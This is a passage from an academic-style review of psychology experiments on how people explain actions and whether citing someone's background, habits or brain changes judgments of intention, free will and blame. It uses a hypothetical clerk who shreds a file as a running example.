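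People can also show what they think of an agent without changing the kind of explanation they give. In Knobe and Malle's example, "she is taking an umbrella because it's going to rain" suggests that the speaker expects rain too. "She is taking an umbrella because she *thinks* it's going to rain" gives the same reason, but the speaker seems to doubt it. In the nine combined studies, observers used phrases like "she thinks" more than actors did (d = 0.45). Observers also cited relatively more desires and fewer beliefs (d = 0.40), probably because they can often use general knowledge to guess what a person wants, whereas her beliefs depend on details that only she may know.

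Listeners notice such differences. In the last experiment of *Conceptual structure and social functions of behavior explanations*, they used features of an explanation to infer what the explainer was trying to do. If a phrase like "she thinks" suggests to them that the speaker is distancing himself from the agent's belief, they learn something about him as well as about her.

This is the closest these studies come to measuring an explanation's effect on its audience, and it concerns the audience's opinion of the speaker. It doesn't show whether the explanation changes how intentional the audience thinks the act was or how much blame they think the agent deserves.

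### Strange acts

One might expect people to cite background mainly when an act is so strange that they can't imagine a reason for it, such as trying to put a hairbrush into a car's ignition, an example from *Puzzles of Human Behavior* (Korman, 2017). The philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe argued in 2007 that we find it easy to cite beliefs and desires for everyday acts only because those acts follow familiar scripts. Without a script, he thought, we cite habits, upbringing and personality instead.

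Attribution theorists reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They argue that an act is better evidence about a person when few other people would do it. Robbing a bank, for example, is much better evidence of dishonesty than lying about one's age, so a bank robbery should make people think of the robber's traits.

Korman and Malle (2016) tested these ideas in *Grasping for Traits or Reasons?* with four studies in which people explained puzzling actions in their own words. Participants overwhelmingly cited mental states and struggled to come up with traits or other background factors. In the hairbrush example, people apparently ask what she could have been thinking, and may answer that she mistook it for her key, before they ask how she was brought up.

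Korman explains how this could be true even if strange acts make people think about traits. Deciding what someone is like is a different task from explaining what she did. We may conclude from a robbery that the robber is dishonest and still answer "why did she do it?" by saying that she needed money.

One could argue in Ratcliffe's defense that the question is still open, because some of the numbers in the earlier studies support the opposite conclusion.

 

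When Malle and colleagues asked students in Study 4 to remember a stranger's puzzling action, the students gave about as many causal histories (0.49) as reasons (0.46). In Study 2, where the actions were mostly ordinary, observers gave more than twice as many reasons as histories. Study 4's results may differ from Korman and Malle's because Korman and Malle supplied the actions, whereas the students in Study 4 chose them from memory. Perhaps we remember a stranger's action as puzzling when we never found out the reason for it. Korman and Malle's comparison with ordinary actions also relied on earlier studies with different participants.

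### Groups

O'Laughlin and Malle (2002) found that people explain the actions of groups and individuals in systematically different ways. Malle and colleagues therefore removed behaviors performed by groups, which made up 2 percent of the behaviors in the Study 3 conversations.

The theory suggests that the difference might arise because people who act separately can have different reasons. Suppose that forty clerks in different branches of a company all destroy old files. One wants the shelf space, another is hiding an error, and a third thinks the files are duplicates. It's much easier to say that the company never trained them to keep records than to list forty reasons. But if the clerks met and agreed to destroy the files, they could have a common reason, and an explainer could cite it just as for one person. Consistent with this, Waytz (2011) cites O'Laughlin and Malle among the evidence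 that people attribute more mind to groups whose members act jointly.

In the first case, the explainer cites background because of the number of agents. He can do this without thinking that any clerk acted less deliberately than she would have alone.

### Why a correlation with blame proves little

Suppose a researcher asks the clerk's coworkers why she shredded the file and how much they blame her, and those who mention her old office blame her less. Thinking about her background may have made them more lenient, or they may already have been lenient and mentioned the old office to excuse her.

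Background explanations could just as well correlate with *more* blame. If Study 6 is right, coworkers who like the clerk will try to work out her reasons, while those who don't care about her will say whatever comes to mind, including that she came from a sloppy office. The second group may also blame her more. Again, the explanation need not have had any effect on blame.

The problem is worse when people explain different acts. In Study 4, observers chose less socially desirable behaviors than actors did (an average of 0.59 compared with 1.31) and also gave more causal histories. Pooling all these explanations might show a link between causal histories and less desirable behavior simply because observers supplied more of both.

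Malle and colleagues found a similar problem with personality traits in Study 5. Observers cited fewer traits than actors for intentional behavior (d = -0.45) and about as many for unintentional behavior (d = 0.02). Yet if the researchers had combined all the behaviors, observers would have seemed to cite *more* traits than actors (d = 0.15). They explain that this is because people cite traits more often for intentional behavior, and observers tend to explain more intentional behavior than actors do.

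Asking everyone about the same act avoids this problem, but people would still choose their explanations based on what they know and feel about the clerk. To find out whether an explanation changes blame, a researcher has to randomly assign people one explanation or the other and then ask for their judgments, as several experimenters have done.

Even then, the wording can affect the results. If one group reads that the clerk shredded the file "because she thought nobody needed it" and another reads about her old office, the word "thought" may suggest to the first group that somebody did need it. If the clerk's friend brings up her past to explain what she did, listeners may suspect him of making excuses and blame her more as a result. An experimenter can reduce both problems by stating each explanation as a plain fact and making clear in both versions what the clerk believed about the file.

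## Whether background causes make an action seem less intended or less chosen

In the most direct test, participants would all read that the clerk shredded the file, along with one of three randomly assigned versions: her reason, a causal-history explanation (her old office), or no explanation. They would then rate how intentional the act was and how much choice and control she had. A non-exhaustive search found no such experiment, so it is still a conjecture that a causal-history explanation makes an act seem less intentional than a reason explanation does.

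Some studies come fairly close to testing this. Malle's experiment with the speeding driver measured intention but left out causal histories. In *Not so bad after all*, Korman, Cusimano and colleagues (2014) had people describe an offense of their own, rate their blame, explain what they did, and rate their blame again. But the study compared beliefs with desires, which are both reasons, and did not report judgments of intention.

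Adam Feltz and colleagues compared motives with background causes in a study described in Björnsson and Persson's *A Unified Empirical Account of Responsibility Judgments*. Participants read about a world where earlier events determine everything that happens, and where John kills his wife so that he can marry his lover. They rated how far they agreed that John was morally responsible, and later explained why he did it. Those who cited his motives had agreed more than those who cited events outside his control. But participants chose their own explanations after judging him, so they may have picked ones that matched their verdicts. Someone can also think that John wasn't responsible and still be quite sure that he meant to kill her.

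In most of the other relevant experiments, the researchers chose the explanation, but they compared one kind of background with another. These experiments help with the narrower question of how a background explanation could change the way an act looks. The listener may stop thinking about the agent's reasoning, come to believe that it made no difference, or accept that it made a difference but see it as less important.

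### Leaving the reasoning out

If mentioning the clerk's old office makes her action seem less intended only because her reason is left out, adding that she thought nobody needed the file should easily reverse the effect. The effect should also be small for acts that people rarely do by accident. If we hear that a man robbed a bank because he grew up among bank robbers, we know he meant to do it even without hearing that he wanted the money.

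Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) found some indirect evidence in an experiment that Cova reviews in *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism*. Participants read about "Universe A", where earlier events completely cause everything, including every human decision. Asked whether a person in this universe could be morally responsible, 86 percent said no. Other participants read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside because he wants to be with his secretary. Of this group, 72 percent said he was fully morally responsible. Bill's decision was as completely caused as any other in Universe A, but the second group also knew his reason for it.

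However, the second group also read about a named man, his plan and the deaths of four people. Nichols and Knobe thought that emotion made the difference. In a further experiment, 64 percent said that a man in Universe A who rapes a stranger could be fully responsible, compared with 23 percent for a man who cheats on his taxes. Cova gives two reasons to doubt this explanation. When he and Feltz combined all known attempts to repeat the comparison, the difference between the emotional and unemotional crimes was very small. Also, patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotional reactions judged concrete cases much as healthy people did.

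So emotion probably explains little of the gap between Bill and people in general, but Bill's motive may not explain it either. To find out, an experimenter would have to describe the same fire with and without the secretary.

### Chemical imbalances and abusive parents

If some backgrounds excuse more than others, omitting the agent's reasons can't be the whole explanation, because a story can omit them whatever background it cites. Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005), in *Explaining Away Responsibility*, gave college students and suburban residents short stories that explained undesirable behavior by either physiology, such as a chemical imbalance, or experience, such as having abusive parents. The stories also varied in how uniformly people with the same background behave this way, and in whether the behavior responds to deterrence.

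Physiological explanations excused people more than experiential ones did. Participants were also more likely to call behavior with a physiological explanation "automatic", and less likely to think willpower or character played a part in it. The other two factors had smaller effects, and deterrence made a significant difference only when the explanation was physiological.

Uniformity had a surprisingly small effect. The kind of cause mattered more to participants than how reliably it led to the behavior. If they were trying to estimate whether the person could have acted differently, they should care a great deal whether nearly everyone with that background does the same thing or only a few do. The result for deterrence may have a similar explanation. When a man with a chemical imbalance stops because he might be punished, he is evidently taking the punishment into account, and his behavior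 looks less like a symptom. Participants may have already assumed that a man with abusive parents could take punishment into account.

Monterosso and colleagues suggest that physiological explanations lead people to stop thinking of the behavior as goal-directed. In Malle's terms, people would hear "he had a chemical imbalance" as a cause explanation instead of as the history of his reasons. This interpretation fits the word "automatic" and suggests that the behavior also seemed less intentional. Automatic doesn't mean unintentional, though, since a smoker may light a cigarette automatically and still say that she meant to.

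The experiment is less informative about abusive parents. Having abusive parents excused behavior less than a chemical imbalance did, but it may still have excused it somewhat. Comparing these two backgrounds also can't show how either would compare with a reason.

### Brains and minds on the planet Erta

People may have excused behavior caused by a chemical imbalance because the imbalance sounds like an illness. Nahmias (2006), in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, avoided this problem by describing only healthy agents. His participants read about the planet Erta, where people look, talk and behave much as we do but have far more advanced science. In one version, neuroscientists have discovered that genes and physical environment completely cause chemical reactions and neural processes in the brain, which in turn completely cause everything an Ertan decides and does. In the other,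 psychologists have discovered that genes and upbringing completely cause thoughts, desires and plans, which in turn completely cause everything an Ertan decides and does.

The psychological version is a complete causal history. An Ertan's upbringing gives her certain desires, and she acts on them. It goes further than an ordinary causal history because it makes her action inevitable. Nobody who mentions the clerk's old office means that it made the shredding inevitable.

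| | Brain version | Psychological version |
|---|---|---|
| Ertans can act of their own free will | 18% (4 of 22) | 72% (18 of 25) |
| Ertans deserve credit or blame for their actions | 19% (4 of 21) | 77% (17 of 22) |

Most people thus accepted that an upbringing could determine everything the Ertans did without taking away their free will. In earlier studies by Nahmias and three collaborators, between two thirds and four fifths of participants likewise said that people in fully determined worlds act freely and are morally responsible. In one of those worlds, genes and upbringing determined every action.

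The sample in the Erta study was small, and the way Nahmias selected it makes the gap look bigger. The table includes only students who had never taken a philosophy course and who answered comprehension questions correctly. About a third of those who read the brain version got these questions wrong, and 75 percent of that third said the Ertans had free will. Including them would roughly double the figure of 18 percent. Nahmias suspects that they could not accept the story and answered according to their beliefs about real people. That is a fair reason to exclude them, but it also suggests that many people who hear a brain explanation in ordinary life will not believe it is complete.

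The two versions differ in the background they describe as well as in the step between background and action. The brain version mentions "physical environment" where the psychological version mentions "upbringing", so some participants may have been reacting to the kind of background, as Monterosso and colleagues' participants did.

Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran (2007) repeated the comparison with our own world. According to Björnsson and Persson's summary, 89 percent of participants agreed at least somewhat that people should be held responsible if psychologists made the discovery, and 41 percent if neuroscientists did. The difference was considerably smaller when participants judged people on another planet or particular actions. This is somewhat at odds with the Erta study, which found a large gap for people on another planet. The smaller difference for particular actions also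 means that a brain explanation of a particular crime should excuse less than these percentages suggest.

Nahmias mentions another way to read his results. Perhaps people think that nobody can be free in a determined world, but only the brain version made them take the determinism seriously. When they read about thoughts and plans, they may have imagined that the Ertans could still choose which ones to have. His results don't rule this out. If this is right, people who hear a causal history still see the action as chosen mainly because they don't believe the history determined it. The clerk's coworkers would then probably still see her as acting freely, since no one is likely to tell them that her old office determined everything she did.

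### Measuring bypassing

Nahmias's own explanation is that the brain version suggests bypassing. On his account, participants conclude that neurons alone cause the Ertans' actions, and that the Ertans would have done the same things whatever they believed, wanted or decided. Almost everyone agrees that such a person isn't free, including philosophers who think that determined people can be free.

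Nahmias and Dylan Murray (2011) tried to measure this impression. They gave participants descriptions of determined universes and asked how far they agreed with four statements: that a person's decisions have "no effect on what they end up being caused to do," that the same is true of their wants, that it is true of their beliefs, and that a person has no control over what they do. They averaged the answers into a bypassing score. They found that differences in this score could statistically account for the whole effect of the descriptions on judgments of freedom and responsibility, a result called full mediation.

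The fourth statement is a problem because saying that a person has no control comes close to repeating that the person isn't free, rather than giving a reason to think so. The other three statements also use the phrase "being caused to do", which may itself suggest that something is forcing the person to act.

David Rose and Shaun Nichols (2013) objected that the data fit the opposite order just as well. People may first decide that nobody in Universe A is free or responsible, and then agree that wants and beliefs have no effect there. When Rose and Nichols ran their own study and used software to compare the two orders, the opposite order fitted better.

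Cova first answers that this order makes little psychological sense, because people who think determinism alone rules out freedom have no need to claim that wants have no effect. This seems to overlook the possibility that they might agree with the statements about wants simply because the statements sound like a way of saying that nobody there is free.

His second answer is stronger. He generated artificial data for 200 imaginary participants, in which the description affected bypassing and bypassing affected judgments of free will. He then added random errors, like those that occur when people misunderstand a question. A few errors were enough to make bypassing seem to explain only part of the description's effect on free will judgments. When he added more errors to the bypassing scores than to the free will scores, the software selected the wrong causal order. This doesn't prove that the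 same thing happened in Rose and Nichols's study.

Gunnar Björnsson (2014) asked participants to rate a statement that earlier events cause an action by affecting what the agent believes and wants. He called this "throughpass", the opposite of bypassing. Anyone who thinks that wants make no difference should reject this statement, but participants who agreed more with the bypassing statements also agreed slightly *more* with it.

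Cova thinks people understood "what a person wants" to mean what the person *really* wants. If a hypnotist gives a man an irresistible desire to be cruel to a woman he loves, the man acts on a desire, but what he really wants doesn't affect what he does. To test this, Cova wrote a story in which a neuroscientist, John, gets his aunt's neighbor Bill to kill her. Depending on the version, John takes control of Bill's body, gives him an irresistible urge to kill, or offers him money that Bill badly needs. Bill either hated the aunt or was her friend, and each cell of the table gives the numbers for those two cases in that order. The scale runs from -3 to 3, and 499 people took part.

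| Participants' agreement that | Body control | Implanted urge | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill was morally responsible | -2.15 / -2.38 | -1.08 / -1.94 | 2.12 / 2.21 |
| Bill had free will | -2.70 / -2.77 | -2.16 / -2.74 | 0.58 / 0.55 |
| Bill's mental states had no effect (bypassing) | 1.85 / 2.39 | 1.13 / 1.89 | -1.44 / -1.27 |
| Earlier events worked through Bill's beliefs and wants (throughpass) | 0.11 / 0.59 | 1.08 / 1.43 | 0.59 / 0.78 |

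The throughpass statement is evidently a bad measure. People leaned slightly toward agreeing with it even when John was directly moving Bill's body, and they agreed less when Bill took the money than when he had an implanted urge. This considerably weakens Björnsson's objection.

But Cova's defense makes high bypassing scores harder to interpret. People also agreed with the bypassing statements when Bill acted on an implanted urge, although the urge was a mental state and obviously had an effect. If they agreed because the urge wasn't truly Bill's, then a high bypassing score may show only that they don't see the act as coming from the real person, and it doesn't show that they think mental states do nothing. Somebody who believes that no determined person is the true source of her acts could therefore get a high score without any confusion about how beliefs and desires work.

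The case for bypassing is stronger when it is based on the Erta study, in which Nahmias varied what participants read about the causes of an action. We can be fairly confident that people consider agents freer when those causes are described as working through thoughts and desires. It's less clear that, when the causes are described in other terms, people deny the Ertans freedom because they think the Ertans' thoughts and desires have no effect.

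### When the motive stops standing out

On Björnsson and Persson's account, people could withhold responsibility without believing in bypassing at all. They propose that to judge someone responsible for an event is already to explain the event by what she cares about or fails to care about. They call these values, concerns and insensitivities her "motivational structure". According to their Explanation Hypothesis, people hold an agent responsible to the extent that they think that:

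- this kind of motivational structure tends to lead to events of this kind;
- it is a significant part of the explanation of this event;
- it is of a kind that blame or praise can change;
- it is morally significant.

The second condition is the important one here. Suppose lightning strikes a house and it burns down. Oxygen was as necessary for the fire as the lightning was, but we take oxygen for granted. We could also say that positive and negative charges had separated in the atmosphere, but people would ask what that had to do with the house. The lightning satisfies us because it is unusual and its connection to the fire is obvious. A fire engineer who wants to know why this house burned when others struck by lightning did not might find the attic insulation a better explanation.

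The clerk's wish to hide an error can seem more or less important in the same way. A coworker who wonders why she shredded a file when nobody else in the office destroys files will probably explain it by that wish. An auditor who has noticed that people trained at her old firm keep destroying files will be more interested in the firm, and will see the wish as one step in the causal chain. He may hold her less responsible, but he can still know that she wanted to hide the error and acted on that wish, so he has no reason to think she shredded the file by accident.

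Björnsson and Persson explain threats in a similar way. When the clerk shreds the file under threat of being fired, her wish to keep her job is so normal that the threat stands out instead. *The Explanatory Component of Moral Responsibility* applies this idea to a disagreement among philosophers. Some feel that causes outside an agent's control undermine responsibility, while others care only about how the act relates to the agent when she chooses. On this account, a story about a determined universe makes the earlier causes stand out, and a story about Bill and his secretary makes Bill's motives stand out again. Björnsson later extended the approach to ignorance in *Explaining (away) the epistemic condition on moral responsibility*. On his view, ignorance excuses people unless they should have known better.

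In the most direct test of the hypothesis, participants read stories such as one about Kevin, who sees a dog in a hot car, decides it's none of his business and goes shopping. The dog passes out. Participants rated how responsible Kevin was and how much they agreed that the dog passed out because he "didn't care enough" about it. Across 15 stories and 463 pairs of answers, the two ratings correlated at 0.71. For four of the stories, other participants answered only one of the questions, and the averages were still close, so people weren't just making their two answers consistent.

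The correlation is high, but "he didn't care enough" is already a criticism of Kevin. People who blame him will want to agree with it, whether or not explaining his behavior led them to blame him. A better test would have one group ask the auditor's question about an act and another group ask the coworker's question, then compare how responsible each group finds the agent.

The hypothesis does help explain an old puzzle about how people judge side effects. In a 2003 experiment by Knobe, a company chairman starts a program for profit, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. In another version, the program will help the environment, and he doesn't care about that either. Björnsson and Persson used a very similar story and asked people to rate the chairman's responsibility from 0 to 6. The average was 5.3 for the harm and 1.4 for the benefit, with 33 people in each group. They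 argue that because we expect people to care about the environment, the chairman's indifference stands out as an explanation of the harm, but it doesn't explain the benefit.

People are also much more willing to say that the chairman *intentionally* harmed the environment than that he intentionally helped it. Björnsson and Persson would be surprised if this had a completely different explanation. If they are right, making a motive stand out less could lower judgments of intention as well as responsibility. But the chairman foresaw the effect on the environment as a side effect and didn't aim at it. The clerk aimed to destroy the file, and it's hard to see how learning about her old office could make people think she didn't.

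### A tumor and an old office

Charles Whitman planned an attack on strangers in detail and then shot nearly four dozen people, killing 13. He also had a brain tumor. Martin and Cushman (2016) use his case to argue that people can excuse somebody without doubting that he acted intentionally. Whitman's killings were intentional in any ordinary sense, yet it feels as though the tumor "made" him kill, by forcing him or by taking away his alternatives. A background cause can therefore make an action seem less chosen without making it seem less intended. The case also doesn't fit the simplest version of bypassing, because Whitman's planning affected what he did.

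A tumor may be so threatening to perceived choice partly because it is a malfunction. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* found that people thought a brain explanation of a religious, moral or scientific belief supported the belief if the brain mechanism was working normally, but not if it was working abnormally. Genetic explanations had comparable effects, which depended on whether the mechanism worked properly, not on how common it was. If people think about actions similarly, a tumor or a chemical imbalance should reduce perceived choice more than a healthy brain process does. But malfunction can't be the only threat, because most of the participants in Nahmias's table who read about the Ertans denied that the Ertans had free will, even though their brains were working normally.

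Upbringing and culture seem to make actions look much less unfree. Participants excused people less for having abusive parents than for having chemical imbalances, and most thought that the Ertans were free even though genes and upbringing had fixed all their desires. Experiments discussed later also found that wrongdoers' life histories don't change how free their actions are seen as being. But when another person deliberately arranges the background to manipulate an agent into an intentional act, people hold her less responsible for it, as Murray and Lombrozo confirmed in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*.

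Some of the evidence on upbringing is less reassuring if "choice" means having an alternative. In their early studies, Nahmias and his collaborators also asked whether agents in determined worlds could have done or chosen otherwise. The answers often split about evenly and had few consistent connections with the answers about free will and responsibility. So some people who say that an agent acted of her own free will may doubt that she had an alternative. Judgments of free will and responsibility can also differ. When Cova's Bill killed for money that he badly needed, people held him strongly responsible (above 2 on a scale that ends at 3) but were lukewarm about his free will (below 0.6). A researcher might therefore find that the clerk's old office affects whether people think she "could have done otherwise" but not whether they think she acted freely.

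The same background can also sound like either kind of cause. Suppose a man hides his mistakes because his parents used to beat him for them. A psychiatrist might say the beatings damaged the way his brain handles stress, while a friend might say they taught him never to let anyone find out. Both could be true, but the friend's explanation tells us why he wants to hide his mistakes and still leaves him to decide how. The psychiatrist's explanation will probably make him seem less able to choose, because it mentions damage and a brain process.

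## How an explanation lowers or raises blame

A background explanation that makes someone seem less able to choose won't necessarily make people blame them less. Most of the experiments on upbringing, brains and deterministic worlds asked how *responsible* someone was. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) call responsibility a "hopelessly equivocal concept." Researchers have used the word to mean causing an outcome, intending it, having a duty to prevent it, and being to blame for it. Someone who kills in self-defense is responsible for the death in the first two senses, but most people don't blame them.

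Malle and his coauthors therefore leave responsibility out of their own theory, the path model of blame, and divide it into narrower questions.

### Two paths to blame

According to the path model, an observer who ends up blaming someone goes through four steps:

1. She notices an event that violates a norm.
2. She decides whether an agent caused it.
3. She decides whether the agent caused it intentionally.
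4. If it was intentional, she considers the agent's reasons. If it wasn't, she considers whether the agent had a duty to prevent it (obligation) and was able to (capacity).

Suppose the clerk's coworkers find that a client's file is gone. If a burst pipe destroyed it, they may be annoyed, but they have nobody to blame unless someone was supposed to look after the pipe. If the clerk shredded it, they will want to know whether she meant to. If she picked up the wrong folder, they will blame her only if they think that looking after the files was her job and that she could have checked the label.

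If she shredded the file on purpose, her coworkers consider her reasons. They blame her a great deal if she wanted to hide an error, but very little if she wanted to keep a client's address from a violent ex-husband. The second reason is a justification, which makes an intentional act more acceptable without suggesting that it was an accident or that she couldn't help it.

People can sometimes go through several steps at once. A listener who hears "She shredded it to hide an error" learns who destroyed the file, that she meant to, and that her reason was bad.

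Guglielmo and Malle tested the order of the steps in experiments that Malle and colleagues summarize. Participants read incomplete descriptions of norm violations and could ask any questions they wanted before deciding who was to blame. When they knew only that something bad had happened, they mostly asked who or what had caused it. Once they knew a person had caused it, they mostly asked whether it was intentional, and once they knew it was intentional, they mostly asked about the person's reasons. In a second version, the experimenters offered participants particular kinds of information. Participants were quickest to accept the kind that came next in the model, even when they had only two seconds to decide.

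The first version is fairly good evidence that people who want to blame someone for an intentional act look for her reasons before they look for her history. The second version can't show this, because the experimenters offered participants only the kinds of information already in the model, so nobody could ask about the person's childhood.

Monroe and Malle tested the division into two paths by timing people as they changed their minds. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident, and rated how much they blamed him. They then learned either whether he could have prevented it or his reason for doing it. People took longer to revise their blame when they learned his reason, presumably because they first had to decide that he had meant to do it. They were still slower when most of the stories changed from an apparent accident to an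 intentional act, so surprise doesn't explain the delay.

### Where the old office could come in

Coworkers who follow these steps never ask where the clerk learned her job. If she shredded the file on purpose, they consider only her reasons. A causal history may make her look less in control, as *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science for AI researchers, also notes. But the path model's step for what the agent could have prevented applies only to unintentional acts.

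Threats fit the model better. Malle and his coauthors describe a man who tries to rob a gas station, and they count possible coercion among his reasons. A clerk who shreds a file because her manager threatens to fire her wants to keep her job, which is a reason many people would accept. A clerk who learned bad habits in her old office may also have had less choice than she seems to, but her history doesn't give her an acceptable reason.

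A causal history could still change blame indirectly. A listener who mistakes it for a cause explanation would treat the act as unintentional and follow the other path to blame. A listener might also use it to guess the clerk's reason. A clerk from an office without records may well think old files are useless, which is a more forgivable reason than wanting to hide an error.

Third, an explanation might affect whether people can blame the clerk at all. In the path model, they can blame her only if she can understand and remember norms and adjust her behavior to them. Infants and some mentally ill people lack these abilities, so people blame them less or not at all. A few years in a sloppy office wouldn't take these abilities away from the clerk, though a severe brain injury might.

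Malle and colleagues do not seem to have settled whether an offender's history of child abuse is relevant to blame. They raise the question without answering it when they criticize psychologists for assuming that certain facts about an offender are irrelevant.

### Good reasons, bad reasons and no reason

Selfish and vengeful goals tend to increase blame, as do goals that suggest further offenses, such as buying drugs with stolen money. Serving a greater good or believing that one is under attack tends to reduce it. Children master these distinctions gradually between the ages of about five and nine, later than the other parts of blame.

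The offenders in Korman and colleagues' study cited far more beliefs than desires when they explained what they had done, which makes sense if they were trying to justify themselves. If a clerk shreds a file, "I thought we had a copy" makes it look like a reasonable mistake about the facts, whereas "I wanted the shelf space" only shows what the clerk gained. But when people had blamed themselves heavily at first, even citing beliefs did not lower their second rating of blame.

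Perhaps some offenses are so serious that no believable reason could justify them. People who already feel very guilty may also be harder to persuade, particularly by their own explanations. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities, because participants chose both the offense and the explanation. They also rated their own blame, and other people may be less persuaded by an explanation like "I thought we had a copy." Still, if beliefs excuse better than desires, observers' explanations would tend to excuse the agent less, because observers tend to cite fewer beliefs than agents do.

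None of this tells us what happens when someone cites a causal history. As we saw, that should depend on which reason the history replaces, and the path model suggests how:

| Listeners hear about the old office instead of | Expected effect on blame | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "She wanted to hide an error" | Lower | They don't learn of a selfish motive |
| "She wanted to protect a client" | Higher | They don't learn of a justification |
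| No explanation at all | Could go either way | They use the old office to guess at her reason |

An experimenter could separate the effect of the history from the effect of the missing reason by giving all participants the same reason and telling only half of them about the old office. Under the path model, people who know that the clerk wanted to hide an error have no obvious ground for blaming her less when they also learn where she was trained. A reliable drop in blame would therefore be a problem for the model, unless the history also changed how justified or capable she seemed. The experiments on life-history narratives discussed later come closest to this design.

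### Turning a doorknob the wrong way

The clearest evidence here that someone's past can reduce blame comes from a study of habits. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) told participants about a man who has just started a job at a new company. Someone warns him that his office doorknob works if he turns it clockwise but gets stuck if he turns it the other way. He turns it counter-clockwise anyway, and a coworker is trapped in the office all day until a handyman comes.

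The researchers varied only how the doorknobs in the man's home worked. In one version they turned counter-clockwise, so he had a habit of making exactly this movement. In the other they turned clockwise, so his mistake went against his habit. Participants judged both versions, in random order, and rated how much they blamed him from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The table gives their average ratings in four experiments, the last three of which each had some additional feature.

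| Experiment | Mistake went against his habit | Mistake fitted his habit |
|---|---|---|
| 2a: basic story | 68.59 | 47.51 |
| 2b: participants first choose an explanation | 38.60 | 29.68 |
| 3: he acts at once or hesitates | 52.50 | 45.55 |
| 4: he is distracted or focused | 48.96 | 38.60 |

Each time, people blamed him less when he was used to turning doorknobs that way. They also blamed him less when he was distracted by thoughts of a meeting with his boss (38.90) than when he was focused (48.66). Whether he hesitated first made no difference.

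Few participants thought he had trapped his coworker on purpose, so these results don't show that a causal history reduces blame for an intentional act. In Experiment 2a, 41 people chose among three explanations of what he did: habit, accident, or wanting to trap her. When the mistake fitted his habit, 32 chose habit, 8 accident, and only 1 wanting to trap her. When it went against his habit, 27 chose accident, 9 habit, and 5 wanting to trap her.

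The experiments mostly compare two kinds of mistake. Of the 40 participants in Experiment 2b, those who had explained the man's mistake as an accident blamed him more than those who had explained it as a habit. The few who thought he had planned it blamed him the most.

Gershman and colleagues offer two reasons why people might forgive habits more easily than accidents. Habits are often useful, while carelessness rarely is, so we have more reason to discourage carelessness. A habit may also be harder to overcome, which would make the mistake seem less preventable. The second reason fits the path model well, because the man's past bears on his *capacity* to prevent the accident. The clerk's old office could reduce blame in the same way if she had shredded the file without thinking, as she used to shred every piece of paper there. It is much less clear that her old office could reduce blame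 if she had thought about the file and decided to destroy it.

Legal practice is stricter. Where Anglo-American courts have dealt with habits at all, they have treated habitual acts as voluntary and held people fully liable for them. Some participants were lenient for yet another reason, as many said the company was partly to blame for not fixing the door.

Participants also gave the lowest ratings in Experiment 2b, where they had to choose an explanation before they judged the man. Choosing an explanation may not have caused this, since the ratings varied a good deal between the other experiments too. But *Account-giving for a corporate transgression influences moral judgment* reported a similar effect. Its 324 student participants either had to explain a company's use of child labor or only read about it, and those who had to explain it condemned it less. Someone who works out why the clerk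 shredded the file may therefore become more lenient herself, whatever effect her explanation has on the people who hear it.

### Backgrounds that make things worse

"She is a secretive person" is also a causal history, but it sounds like an accusation. In *Blame for Hum(e)an beings*, Murray, O'Neill and colleagues tested whether learning about a person's character changes blame even when people already know what that person intended. In their first study, 151 participants read about Jim, who takes his roommate's ice cream or spoils a TV show for him. The story made clear whether Jim did it accidentally or on purpose. Participants rated how much the roommate should blame Jim, learned something about his character, and then changed their rating by up to three points in either direction.

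Participants raised their blame of Jim by 1.76 points on average after learning that he had a vice such as dishonesty, and lowered it by 0.52 points after learning that he had a virtue such as honesty. Differences in how intentional they thought his behavior was did not explain these changes.

The trait had to be relevant to the offense. In a second study, with 159 people, relevant traits such as selfishness moved blame by 0.76 points in the expected direction, while irrelevant ones such as poor hygiene moved it by 0.14, which was not reliably different from zero. Participants found the irrelevant vices just as undesirable as the relevant ones, so they weren't simply blaming Jim for being unpleasant.

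Murray and colleagues conclude that people blame someone more for an act that shows what he is like "deep down" than for one that seems out of character. A third study, with 351 participants, supported this. Their conclusion would also explain why two causal histories of the same act could have opposite effects on blame. People may see the clerk's secretiveness as part of her, and the old office as something that happened to her. But if they think the old office made her secretive, it is hard to predict which they will care about more.

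In the first study, Jim's character oddly changed people's blame about as much when he had taken the ice cream by accident as when he had taken it on purpose, although an accident shouldn't reveal that he is dishonest. Perhaps learning about his character made some participants doubt that it was an accident. The researchers also described Jim's character without saying that he took the ice cream *because* he was dishonest, so the study tests how a trait affects blame, and only indirectly how an explanation that cites the trait does.

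A background can make someone look dangerous as well as bad. According to Malle and colleagues, people use an agent's reasons partly to predict what she will do next. A causal history can also help them predict this, and may suggest a longer-lasting problem. The clerk may never shred a file again if she did it once to hide one error, but she probably will if she learned to shred everything she finds inconvenient.

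It isn't obvious that they should also blame her more. Malle and his coauthors list avoiding an offender as a separate response from trying to change her behavior, and people might consider a man with a violent brain disorder extremely dangerous but not blame him at all. However, people do blame someone more when she repeats an offense after others have blamed her for it, because they expect her to have corrected her false beliefs or taken more care. So "that's how she always did it at her old office" could count against her if someone there had told her to stop.

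Finally, a background explanation can fail to lower blame because of who gives it. Suppose a coworker confronts the clerk, and the clerk answers that nobody kept records where she learned the job. In Malle and colleagues' account of blame as a conversation, the coworker wants an answer that repairs the relationship, such as an admission, a good justification, an apology or an offer to make up for the damage. The clerk has offered none of these, so even if her answer is true, she may seem to be avoiding the issue, and her coworker may become angrier.

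This is plausible, but the research Malle and his coauthors draw on concerns complaints and arguments in general, and they admit there is little data on what makes blame persuasive. An experimenter could test it by having people hear the same sentence about the old office from the clerk, a friend of hers, or someone with no stake. If only the clerk's version backfired, people would be reacting to her excusing herself rather than to the background information.

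### Does blame come first?

So far, we have assumed that people first judge what the clerk did and why, and then blame her accordingly. Mark Alicke thinks that it often happens the other way around. In Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, blame depends on three kinds of control:

- whether the person freely chose her behavior (did the clerk decide to use the shredder, or did somebody force her hand?);
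- whether her behavior caused the harm (did shredding the file destroy the information, or was there a copy?);
- whether she wanted and foresaw the harm (did she know that a client needed the file?).

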